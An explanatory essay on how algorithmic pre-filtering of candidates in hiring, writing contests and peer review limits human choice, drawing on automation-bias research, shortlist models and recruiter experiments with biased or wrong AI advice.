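# Human Responsibility When Algorithms Pre-Filter Choices in Hiring, Contests and Peer Review

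## What does it mean for an algorithm to pre-filter a choice?

Algorithmic pre-filtering means using software to reject, rank or score candidates before a person chooses among them. Employers use it on job applications. Contest organisers, scientific conferences and research funders can use it on stories, papers and grant proposals, and some have begun to. In most of these settings a person still makes the final choice, so the organisation can truthfully say that a human decided, but how much that person decided depends on how the software had already narrowed, ranked or scored the pool.

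Suppose that 1,000 people apply for one job. An algorithm cuts the applications to a shortlist of 20. A hiring manager reads those 20 files, holds some interviews and hires one person. The manager chose among 20 applicants, after the algorithm had excluded the other 980.

The manager preferred one candidate to 19 others and could probably give reasons, but formed no view about the remaining 980. A vendor wrote the software that removed them, and somebody at the company chose the criteria and a shortlist of 20. But nobody looked at applicant 412 and decided against an interview. If a full human review would have advanced applicant 412, the removal was a false rejection, and the manager has no way of knowing that it happened.

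### What the person sees and what stays hidden

A pre-filter is an algorithm that determines which candidates in a pool a person sees, or sees first, before making a decision. Pre-filters can take several forms, which leave the person deciding in quite different positions.

| Form | What the manager sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Hard filter | 20 files | The other 980 files |
| Ranking | 1,000 names in order | In practice, everyone below the point where the manager stops reading |
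| Score | A number beside each name | How the number came about and what it leaves out |
| Pass/fail recommendation | A verdict beside each name | How close the call was |
| Flag for rejection, with human review | A batch of candidates marked for rejection, awaiting confirmation | Whatever is in the files that the reviewer does not open |

A hard filter, whose rejected candidates no human ever sees, can be very crude. The EEOC (2023), the US federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, announced a $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach students in China online. According to the agency's lawsuit, the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, which excluded more than 200 qualified applicants. A filter like this needs only a rule with two age limits, not machine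 learning.

A ranking removes nobody, but it can come close to having the same effect. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues had 142 online participants shortlist one or three candidates from ranked lists of 10 or 20. Participants picked from the lower half of the list 18 per cent of the time when the candidates differed widely in quality, and 31 per cent of the time when they were much alike. If neither order nor quality had mattered, the figure would have been 50 per cent. Part of the gap reflects merit, because the rankings tended to put stronger candidates higher, so the 31 per cent is the better guide to the effect of position. The effect may be stronger in longer lists, since few managers would scroll through 1,000 names.

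Even a simple sort can pre-filter candidates. Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023), in *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, worked with the recruitment staff of a large European company, who sorted candidates on a hiring platform by the fields it offered, such as surname. Some staff searched the whole pool. Others searched only part of it, and the paper models them as stopping once they have enough people who meet the minimum requirements. If two qualified candidates are competing for one place, a recruiter who works this way picks whoever comes first and never opens the other's file. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants qualify, spread evenly through the list, and the recruiter wants 20. The recruiter will find them after about 100 files and leave the other 900 unopened, including about 180 from qualified applicants. For those applicants, sorting by surname has the same effect as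 a hard filter.

A score is just information while the manager can still open any file, but it becomes a hard filter once the employer sets a cut-off. *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says that an application scoring below a set threshold may fail before a recruiter can review it. A pass/fail recommendation gives the manager less information than a score, because a candidate one point below the cut-off gets the same label as one forty points below it.

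Flagging for rejection looks like the gentlest form of pre-filtering because a person confirms the algorithm's proposal and can override it. An override that returns a flagged candidate to the pool is a rescue, which requires somebody to open the file. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example in which software sorts candidates by colour, and a manager reviews some of the "amber" ones but rubber-stamps the rejection of the "red" ones. The regulator treats the red rejections as fully automated, even though a person confirmed them. It also found that human involvement differed within single hiring rounds, with the hiring manager weighing the successful candidate's score, profile and answers but rejecting another candidate with a click because of a low score.

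It is hard to say how often applicants meet a hard filter. A widely repeated claim is that software rejects 75 per cent of résumés before any human looks. *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth* (Williams, 2025) reports that the company Enhancv disputes this, but on the basis of accounts from only 25 US recruiters. By contrast, after talking to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many of those using automated recruitment were likely making decisions without meaningful human involvement. Those employers had volunteered, and the ICO did not audit them. Neither source gives the share of applicants whom no person ever considers. The form of the filter may also matter less than it seems if the people who review the flags do not read the files.

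### Three pipelines

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) divides hiring into four stages. In sourcing, the employer gathers a pool of applicants. Algorithms already help determine who sees the advertisement, so the 1,000 applicants are themselves a filtered group. In screening, the employer cuts the pool down with tools such as questionnaires, games, chatbots and recorded video interviews that software scores. In selection, people interview the remaining candidates and choose whom to hire. In evaluation, the employer assesses the work of those hired, and the resulting records feed back into the tools that source and screen the next pool. Automation is most common in early filtering, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*.

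A writing contest usually has fewer steps. First readers reduce the entries to a longlist, and a panel of judges picks a shortlist and then a winner. An algorithm would most naturally take over some or all of the first reading, and the judges' work would look the same.

In peer review, editors or programme chairs first check submissions for scope and format and can reject some without sending them to reviewers. Reviewers assess the rest, and an editor or chair decides. Software can help with the initial check, help match papers to reviewers, or provide a score or written assessment alongside the reviewers' own. Research funders use a similar process for proposals, often with a panel at the end.

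### Why organisations filter

The most obvious reason to pre-filter applications with an algorithm is volume. Fabris and colleagues put the average at more than 100 candidates per job posting. The recruiters whom Alvarez and colleagues observed aimed to spend one minute on each candidate, and even at that pace 1,000 applications take nearly 17 hours. A fair comparison is therefore between the algorithm and a tired person who spends a minute on each application, since nobody was likely to read all 1,000 carefully.

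Organisations also want consistency, and the ICO accepts that automated tools can deliver it. A program applies the same rule to every file, but whether that is a benefit depends on the rule. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to help sort applicants, using its own past admissions as the model. The program disadvantaged women and people from immigrant backgrounds, as the school's selectors evidently had before it. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) uses "retail bias" for the bias of one human decision-maker, which affects only the cases that person handles, and "wholesale bias" for the bias that results when a single mechanism handles every case.

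Pre-filtering is older than software. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize, open to unpublished short fiction by citizens of Commonwealth countries, had 7,806 entries in 2026, and fewer than 200 reached the longlist, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Longlisted stories for the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026). Entries run from 2,000 to 5,000 words, so the pool held at least 15.6 million words, far more than a panel could read. Readers therefore screen the anonymous entries in several rounds before a chair and five judges see any of them. Stories in languages other than English go to readers of those languages, who select the best for translation. The judges choose about 25 stories from the longlist, then five regional winners, then an overall winner from those five.

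The first readers removed more than 97 per cent of the entries, nearly the same proportion as the algorithm removes in the example of the 1,000 applicants. The judges do not see a story rejected at this stage, just as the hiring manager does not see applicant 412. The Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) states that people read the entries at every stage and that no AI system processes them. The 2026 prize drew attention because of allegations that AI had written winning stories, and the organisers upheld the results after a month's review.

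Judges chose from narrowed lists long before algorithms, so it would be odd to blame algorithms for the narrowing. But when an algorithm acts as a hard filter, nobody reads the candidates it rejects. In a story contest, a human first reader who is unsure about a strange story can pass it on with a note, and the organisers can later ask that reader why a story failed. Several readers will also have different blind spots, so an unusual entry has some chance of reaching one who sees its merit.

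### Automation bias

When a person reviews an algorithm's output, the next question is how closely they check it. Research on this began in aviation, as cockpit computers took over tasks such as calculating routes and diagnosing faults. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They used the term for a habit of relying on automated cues instead of actively searching for information. It is now commonly used more broadly, for the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking. This tendency produces errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag or show it.

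In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that a computer aid fails to report and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students performed a simplified flight task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

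Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. This is a reason not to condemn such tools outright, even though the aid added mistakes that unaided people hardly ever made.

These were students earning course credit, but Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, found automation bias in experts as well as novices. It linked the related problem of complacency, or monitoring a system too little, to situations in which other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Adensamer and colleagues describe similar results from a laboratory study of process control, where operators supervise a plant or another technical system. A fault-diagnosis aid worked well for a while and then gave faulty advice. Every participant had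 become complacent to some degree, and errors of commission occurred among those who had become highly complacent.

These findings must be applied to hiring with some care, because a hard filter changes what an error of omission is. Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them throughout, and missed events because they did not look at them. A manager with 20 files has no such gauge to check. If the filter has removed applicant 412, the manager will not find that applicant however carefully they read the files, so training in scepticism will not help. The organisation has built the omission into the procedure, so it would be unfair to call it the manager's bias.

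When a filter wrongly rejects an applicant, the mistake also goes unnoticed. Colleagues will notice within months if the manager hires somebody unsuitable from the shortlist. But if the filter removes the best applicant, the job goes to someone adequate, and the employer's records look fine because they cover only the people it hired. Skitka could count the missed events because she had planted them, whereas an employer does not know how many good candidates were among the 980.

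The iTutorGroup case shows that detecting a filter can take a lot of luck. According to the EEOC's complaint, as reported by the trade publication HR Dive, one applicant gave her real date of birth and was immediately rejected. About a day later she applied again, changing only her birth date to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview. The company denied the allegations when it settled. Most rejected applicants have no reason to run that experiment, and if the filter were subtler than an age limit, they would not know which detail to change.

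### Responsibility in three senses

The question of who is responsible for applicant 412 can be about causal, moral or legal responsibility. People are causally responsible for an outcome if their actions helped produce it, whether or not they are to blame. They are morally responsible if it is fitting to praise them, blame them or demand reasons from them, though philosophers dispute the conditions for this. They are legally responsible if they are answerable under the law, through duties, penalties or claims for compensation.

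Causal responsibility, blame and legal liability can fall on different people. Whoever set the shortlist at 20 helped to cause 980 rejections, perhaps without thinking about any of the applicants. A court might hold the employer liable even if no one there deserves blame. Adensamer and colleagues point out that employees who work with decision software, like the manager, usually keep the final responsibility for their decisions, although in most cases they had no say in whether to use it.

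## How does a filtered list limit the final choice?

Suppose that one of the 1,000 applicants really is the best, a simplification that most of the models below share. To hire her, the manager must have her on the shortlist and then pick her from it, so the chance of success is the product of two chances:

P(best applicant hired) = P(she is on the shortlist) × P(the manager picks her, given that she is on it)

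If the algorithm shortlists her in 90 per cent of searches, and the manager picks her from the shortlist 60 per cent of the time when she is on it, they hire her in 54 per cent of searches (0.9 × 0.6). Better interviews might raise the manager's figure to 80 per cent, and the overall figure to 72 per cent. But even a manager who never made a mistake would hire her in only 90 per cent of searches, because in the rest she is not among the 20.

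Filtering can still improve the final choice even if it limits the chance of picking the best candidate to 90 per cent. The manager picks her 60 per cent of the time from a list of 20, but might find her only 20 per cent of the time when skimming 1,000 files. A shorter list makes the algorithm more likely to drop her, but it also leaves fewer rivals for the manager to choose by mistake. Filtering helps when the second effect is larger.

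### When the pair beats either alone

*When Are Two Lists Better than One* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) analyzes when an algorithm and a human together are more likely to find the best candidate than either alone. In its model, n candidates have a true order of merit. The algorithm ranks them with some errors and passes its top k to a human, who must choose from those k. The human also has an error-prone ranking and picks whichever of the k candidates is highest in it. With k = 1 the algorithm decides alone, and with k = n the human does.

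They mainly used the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, to represent the errors. The probability of a ranking is proportional to e^(−φd), where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy, so rankings with one pair swapped are fairly common and complete reversals are rare.

With three candidates, a shortlist of two and φ = 1 for both judges, the human or the algorithm alone ranks the best candidate first 67 per cent of the time. The algorithm shortlists her 91 per cent of the time, and the human picks her 76 per cent of the time when she is on the list, so the pair succeeds 69 per cent of the time. Donahue and colleagues proved that the pair always beats either judge alone if the two are equally accurate, err independently and use a shortlist of two. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*,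 showed that the pair also beats the human alone with any shortlist longer than one and shorter than the whole pool, such as 20 from 1,000, provided that human and algorithm are equally accurate and agree on which candidates have any value.

People tend to rate whatever is at the top of a list more highly, a tendency called anchoring. In the extreme case, the human treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth and makes random errors around it. Donahue and colleagues proved that the pair then does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate either of them is. In one example with three candidates, the success rate falls from 67 per cent to 55 per cent. Because a fully anchored human adds no information, their departures from the algorithm's first choice are random, and they replace a good choice more often than they correct a bad one. In simulations with five candidates, the pair could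 still do better than the algorithm alone if the anchoring was weak or the shortlist was short.

Shared information causes a similar problem even when the algorithm doesn't sway the manager's judgment. If the algorithm and the manager rely on the same line of a résumé, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

Unequal accuracy is the other obstacle, and its effect depends on whether the human or the algorithm is the better judge. Suppose one judge, working alone, finds the best of three candidates 67 per cent of the time and the other 51 per cent. Together they succeed 63 per cent of the time if the human is the better judge and 58 per cent if the algorithm is. In both cases the better judge would have done better alone. Pairing also helps across a wider accuracy gap when the human is the better judge. With three candidates and a shortlist of two, a human with φ = 1 still gains from an algorithm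 with φ as low as 0.77, but once the algorithm's φ reaches 1.15, adding that human makes the result worse than the algorithm's own first choice.

This happens because a very accurate algorithm almost always puts the best candidate on the shortlist already. Making it more accurate still improves its own first choice, but does little for the human and algorithm together, because their remaining errors come mostly from the human's pick. In a plain-language summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Donahue (2023) noted that algorithms already outperform people in many of the settings where people use them, and concluded that gains from combining the two will probably be very hard to achieve there. It is less clear that this applies to hiring, because an employer who sees only the work of the people it hired can hardly tell whether the software or the manager is the better judge.

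### Why a different judge helps more than a similar one

A filter that ranks options differently from the manager can be more helpful than one that ranks them the same way. Song and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is choosing among three routes and, on her own, mistakes the second-best for the best one time in ten. If a navigation app shows her only the best and worst routes, she always chooses correctly, because she never confuses those two. They proved that for someone who cares only about finding the best option, the most helpful algorithm ranks that option first and all the others in reverse order.

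Narrowing people's options has some experimental support. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about containing a wildfire. At each step an AI agent scored the possible moves, and the system let the player choose only among those that scored close to the best. Players with this system outperformed unaided players by about 30 per cent and the AI agent alone by more than 2 per cent. However, the researchers could use the final scores of many games to tune how many moves the system permitted, and an employer has no comparable scores.

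Who gets hired also depends on how similar the algorithm's criteria are to the manager's. Some employers require shortlists with equal numbers of men and women, partly because US employment law prohibits quotas for the hires themselves. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) shows that this requirement can have very little effect on who is hired if the algorithm and the manager look for the same things.

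Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 applicants are men and 300 are women, equally able on average, and that the algorithm shortlists the ten highest-scoring men and the ten highest-scoring women. If the manager's criteria match the algorithm's exactly, the manager will hire the highest scorer of all 1,000, who would also have made an unbalanced shortlist. The chance that this person is a woman is 30 per cent with either shortlist. If the manager's judgement is unrelated to the algorithm's scores, the balanced shortlist raises the chance of hiring a woman to 50 per cent.

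Real employers fall in between. Parasurama and Ipeirotis studied records of 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. They trained one model to predict the screening decisions and another to predict the hiring managers' decisions. The correlation between the two models' scores averaged 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 means complete agreement. It was higher in finance (0.49) and engineering (0.45) than in legal and public relations jobs (0.35), perhaps because a résumé shows technical skills more clearly.

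They then simulated balanced shortlists for jobs that attracted fewer women than men. Women made up 31 per cent of applicants, 50 per cent of the shortlist and 41 per cent of finalists. In engineering the figures were 23, 50 and 36 per cent. About half of the increase in women's share therefore remained after managers made their choice. These are model estimates of who gets past the first interview, so they do not show who was actually hired. The model also assumes that managers do not change their behaviour when they learn that the employer has balanced the list.

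The share of women falls from 50 to 41 per cent even though the manager in this model applies the same standard to everyone. It falls because the algorithm had to go further down its ranking to fill the women's half of the shortlist, and the manager partly agrees with that ranking. An outsider who saw the drop might wrongly blame it on the manager's bias.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest a filter that chooses men and women whom the manager is likely to rate about equally. In their simulations, this filter increased the number of women hired with little loss of quality, but they had to generate the quality scores artificially because they had no data on job performance. Their theory also implies that hires get better as the filter and the manager use less similar criteria, provided the accuracy of each stays fixed.

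### Correct choices that the filter prevents

A filter can raise the overall success rate and still block choices that the person would have got right. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. A prediction set is a short list of possible answers from which a person has to choose. To measure the harm in a single case, give the person 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both for the answer they gave alone and for the answer they would have given with the system:

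harm = max(0, score alone − score with the system)

Nobody can be sure what the person would have answered with the system, so the full definition takes the expected value of this quantity. It can be above zero only if the person answered correctly without the system.

The definition of harm becomes simpler if we assume that removing wrong options never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one. Harm then occurs exactly when the person was right alone and the filtered list omits the right answer. Researchers can count these cases from unaided answers, before anybody uses the system. The assumption is plausible, but no experiment can verify it, because researchers would have to observe the same person answering the same question with and without the filter in otherwise identical circumstances.

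In a hypothetical example, an employer has 100 vacancies, each with one best applicant. Without a filter, the manager hires the best applicant for 60 of them. A filter removes the best applicant from ten searches, including six of those 60. In the other 90 searches, the manager still hires the 54 best applicants he would have hired before, and the shorter list helps him hire 18 more. The employer's success rate rises from 60 to 72 per cent, but six people who would have been hired lose the job because the filter wrongly rejects them, and the 18 who gain jobs are different people.

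The researchers tested the idea on distorted photographs that people had to assign to one of 16 categories. They used one data set of unaided answers from 145 people and another of answers from 2,751 people who had to choose from a restricted set of categories. Every setting that removed any options caused some harm. There was also a trade-off between accuracy and harm, as the settings with the highest accuracy caused harm in more than 1 per cent of cases.

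An employer could not calculate this figure directly, because vacancies, unlike photographs, have no correct label. It could approximate the figure by having people review a sample of complete applicant pools, and statistical methods exist for choosing a list length that keeps the estimated harm below a limit. The researchers acknowledge that the average may still hide mistakes that fall mainly on one group.

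### The order of the files and the screening procedure

The order of the files also matters in practice, as it did for the recruiters who sorted applicants by surname, although so far we have assumed that the manager considers everyone on the shortlist carefully and equally. Alvarez and colleagues simulated the recruiters' two ways of searching, full and partial, with 120 candidates and six places.

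When good candidates were plentiful, a screener who stopped at the first six acceptable ones still chose a strong group, but probably not the six best, whom a full search would have found. The employer lost little, but individual candidates won or lost a place because of their position in the list. When the list was already ordered partly by quality, stopping early and searching the full list produced much closer results.

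Alvarez and colleagues also modelled fatigue as an error that grows with each file, so two identical candidates could receive different scores. Where good candidates were rare, a tired screener who read all 120 files could choose a worse group than one who stopped early. The screeners always met their quota for a protected group, so a check on group numbers would not have revealed the unequal treatment of individuals. These results depend on an assumed pattern of fatigue, but the paper also cites a study of college admissions officers in which the same applicant fared better after weak applicants than after strong ones.

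Gao and Jiang's *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compares two ways of using a language model to screen résumés. In one, the model judged each résumé in a single step. In the other, an AI agent representing the employer and another representing the candidate exchanged evidence before deciding. The exchange raised the share of applications that advanced from 33.3 to 39.3 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and from 34.0 to 35.5 per cent with Anthropic's Opus 4.7. But it rejected some applications that the single step had advanced, and no change to the single step's cut-off reproduced its selections. Applicants whom only the exchange had selected were less likely to get through again when the researchers reran it, a difference that was clear with GPT-5.5. An employer who monitors only the pass rate could switch procedures and hardly notice that different people now reach the manager.

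### How power divides between list-maker and chooser

In the models above, the list-maker is a helper who sometimes errs, but list-makers can also have preferences, and institutions have long had to deal with this. Barberà and Coelho (2004), in *On the rule of k names*, studied procedures in which one party proposes k candidates and another must appoint one of them. The Catholic Church has used such lists to appoint bishops, and Brazil to appoint the heads of federal universities. Under US civil service law, as they describe it, examiners gave each applicant a numerical score, and the hiring manager had to choose from the top three.

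Suppose a recruiter draws up the list and a manager chooses from it. The recruiter prefers Ana to Ben and Ben to Cara, while the manager prefers Cara to Ben and Ben to Ana. Each knows the other's preferences, and the manager always picks their favourite from the list. If the list has one name, the recruiter proposes Ana, and the manager appoints her. If it has three, the manager appoints Cara. If it has two, the manager will choose Cara whenever she is on it, so the recruiter proposes Ana and Ben, and the manager appoints Ben.

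Now add Dan, whom both of them like least. He will never get the job, but he changes who does.

| Names on the list | Winner among Ana, Ben and Cara | Winner once Dan also applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Ana |
| 2 | Ben | Ana (the recruiter lists Ana and Dan) |
| 3 | Cara | Ben (the recruiter lists Ana, Ben and Dan) |
| 4 | (not possible) | Cara |

By adding Dan, whom the manager would never hire, the recruiter can offer two names and still leave the manager no real choice. The same kind of list helped Alice, who was given one good option and one she would never take. Whether such a list helps or controls the chooser depends on whose favourite the list-maker is trying to get chosen.

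Barberà and Coelho show that choosing from k names gives the chooser the same power over who can win as vetoing k − 1 candidates and letting the proposer appoint anyone else. In the running example, a manager with a shortlist of 20 has the equivalent of 19 vetoes over a pool of 1,000. A recruiter who knew the manager's preferences perfectly could get the manager's 981st choice appointed by listing that person with the 19 candidates the manager likes even less.

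Choosers sometimes have more power than this, because they can make threats. A manager might warn the recruiter that a padded list will lead to a bad appointment or a new search, and a recruiter who believes the warning may produce a better list. A threat has no effect on a hard filter already in operation, although it may persuade the people who configure the filter to change it.

The number of people who make the list also matters. In one of Barberà and Coelho's examples, three proposers each name one of six candidates. Two share a favourite, but the third can still name the candidate whom the chooser likes best, and that candidate wins. If a majority could dictate the whole list, it would keep that candidate off. An employer that replaces several screeners with one algorithm loses this way for a minority view to influence the list.

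An ordinary screening algorithm is not designed to get a particular candidate appointed, so the 981st choice is a worst case. A more realistic benchmark is a filter whose criteria are unrelated to the manager's. The manager's favourite among all 1,000 then has a 2 per cent chance of reaching the shortlist, and their favourite of the 20 on it will on average be about their 48th choice overall. If the filter's criteria match the manager's exactly, the manager gets their first choice, but the algorithm would have picked the same person without the manager.

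Anyone designing a hiring filter faces a conflict. According to Parasurama and Ipeirotis, an employer gets better hires from a filter that rates candidates accurately but differently from the manager. But the more the filter's ratings differ from the manager's, the less likely the manager is to see the people they would have chosen from the full pool.

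## Do recruiters catch the algorithm's mistakes?

A manager who reviews an algorithm's recommendations improves on them only if their overrides correct more mistakes than they introduce. Researchers have tested this by giving people résumés with recommendations that were sometimes wrong or biased. The participants corrected some mistakes, accepted many others and overrode many correct recommendations.

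### Biased advice about equally good candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States chose whom to interview for 16 occupations. They were paid research participants from the website Prolific, not professional recruiters. Eight of the occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and eight were low paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

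In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people. Four of the candidates were qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. All were men, and their names and memberships of student and heritage associations signalled their race. The researchers gave the four work histories that other volunteers had rated as similar in quality. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant picked him. In the remaining scenarios, participants picked three of the four qualified candidates, so one racial group always got two places and the other got one.

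Each participant first completed a scenario without AI, then three in which a green tick or a red cross beside each name showed what an AI supposedly recommended. In the neutral scenario, one white and one non-white candidate got ticks. In the severely biased scenario, both members of one group got ticks and nobody in the other group did. To make the bias in the mildly biased scenario realistic, the researchers had three language models rank the résumés. The models favoured white candidates 61 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the occupation and the groups. Some participants saw recommendations that favoured white candidates at these rates, and others saw the reverse.

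The table gives the estimated chance, in per cent, that a participant gave white candidates two of the three places.

| AI recommendation | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 41 |
| Neutral | 49 | 54 |
| Mild bias towards white candidates | 75 | 70 |
| Mild bias towards non-white candidates | 25 | 23 |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90 | 85 |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 9 | 14 |

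Without AI, participants showed no clear racial preference. When the AI was mildly biased, they favoured each group about as often as it did. Their choices were more skewed when the AI was severely biased, though not quite as skewed as its recommendations.

The study's best-known figure is that people favoured the AI's preferred group up to 90 per cent of the time. This is the chance that the preferred group got two of the three places rather than one, and it applies only to severe bias and well-paid jobs. It does not mean that participants accepted 90 per cent of the recommendations, or that 90 per cent of the people they picked came from that group. The preferred group's share of the places rose from about 50 per cent to about 63 per cent, and the task's rules capped it at 67 per cent.

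The candidates were about equally good, so the ticks may only have broken ties. The experiment is good evidence that a biased algorithm can decide between similar candidates, but it did not test whether people would reject a clearly stronger candidate on its advice. Close choices are probably common when an employer has to select 20 people from 1,000, and a small bias in each can add up to discrimination.

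Participants who said they had disregarded the AI had not always done so. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI was severely biased against those candidates. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them, perhaps because they noticed the stereotypical bias more easily. A manager who sincerely reports ignoring the algorithm's scores could therefore be wrong.

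The researchers also studied the effect of an implicit association test, which measures how closely people associate two ideas, here race and social status, by how quickly they sort words and pictures. Participants who took the test before screening chose Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs about 13 per cent more often than those who took it afterwards. This is weak evidence that the test helps. The order of the tasks had a significant overall effect that depended on the type of job, but no individual comparison was significant, and people's test scores did not predict their choices. The estimate also combines scenarios with and without AI, so it does not show that the test helps people resist a biased algorithm. Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment.

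### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, found that wrong advice from an algorithm swayed even people who screen applications for a living. They showed 694 French professionals a job advertisement for a human resources manager and two short résumés, one of which suited the job much better. Some participants received no advice. Others received a recommendation for either the stronger or the weaker applicant, from either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm called HR Predict.

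The professionals said they trusted the human expert more than the algorithm, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale, but wrong advice from the algorithm influenced them more. Without advice, 35.8 per cent ranked the weaker applicant first, compared with 40 per cent when the human expert recommended that applicant and 55.4 per cent when the algorithm did. Correct advice from the algorithm barely changed the scores they gave the two applicants.

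More than a third chose the weaker applicant without any advice, so automation bias cannot explain the whole 55.4 per cent. The algorithm's advice accounts for about 20 percentage points of it. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux acknowledge that some participants may also have assumed that the algorithm had detected something they had missed, which is not unreasonable. In an exploratory analysis, the more experienced recruiters were somewhat more likely to follow the algorithm's wrong advice.

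In that experiment, each person made only one decision. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) gave participants 16 two-page résumés, one at a time, and a list of criteria for a job at a car company. Half of the applicants met the criteria. The advice, which came from either a colleague or an AI system, was right three times out of four.

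In the experiment with human resources staff, participants judged 71.4 per cent of applicants correctly after right advice and 55.9 per cent after wrong advice, with both sources taken together. Participants without advice were right 68.2 per cent of the time. Suppose that they review 100 résumés at these rates:

| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés | 75 | 25 |
| Recruiter follows the advice | 54 | 11 |
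| Recruiter overrides the advice | 21 | 14 |

The recruiters corrected 14 of the 25 mistakes but also replaced 21 right answers with wrong ones. They made 68 correct decisions, about as many as they would have made without help. Copying the advice every time would have produced 75. It made little difference whether the advice came from a person or an AI.

In three further experiments, the researchers added explanations to the AI's advice, such as highlighting the words that had mattered most, but people still followed wrong advice. Mistakes may be hard to catch because people don't sense that anything is wrong. In the first experiment, students who followed wrong advice rated its quality about as highly as those who followed right advice.

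### Why better AI might lead to less checking

Checking an application takes effort, and the effort seems less worthwhile when the algorithm is usually right. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, turns this idea into a model. A recruiter gains 1 from a correct decision and nothing from a wrong one. At a cost of C, the recruiter can study the application and be certain of deciding correctly. Otherwise they rely on the algorithm, whose signal tells them that the candidate is good with probability P. Checking is worth 1 − C, while relying on the algorithm is worth P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. The recruiter therefore checks only when the signal leaves enough doubt:

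C < P < 1 − C

Suppose that C is 0.2 and that the algorithm is right 75 per cent of the time, with every recommendation equally reliable. Checking is worth 0.8 and relying on the algorithm only 0.75, so the recruiter checks every application and makes no mistakes. If the algorithm improves to 85 per cent, relying on it is worth more than checking, so the recruiter stops checking and 15 per cent of the decisions are wrong. The recruiter is better off than before, but the employer and the applicants get worse decisions. The conflict disappears if the algorithm is perfect, because there are no mistakes to catch.

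To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform, at an average of about $40 an hour plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each had to judge 44 applications for a software engineering job on mathematical ability alone. The applications drew on an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each had a correct answer. Recruiters worked without AI or with an AI that was right about 75 per cent, 85 per cent or all of the time, and the instructions stated its accuracy. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

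| | No AI | Weaker AI | Better AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | – | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| How often recruiters followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time on each application than those with the better AI. However, those with the better AI were not significantly quicker than those with no AI, so the weaker AI changed how long people worked. The groups hardly differed in how often they clicked to reveal information.

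The effect on decisions is also less certain than the paper's title suggests. The one-point difference in accuracy between recruiters using the weaker AI and those using the better one could easily be chance. The weaker AI's lead was clearer on a ten-point measure that also included the recruiters' confidence, but it was only about 0.2 points and barely reached statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this result would replicate. He points out that the recruiters also read different descriptions of the two tools, such as "a few mistakes" for the better one and "some mistakes" for the weaker one, so the wording may have mattered more than the tools' accuracy.

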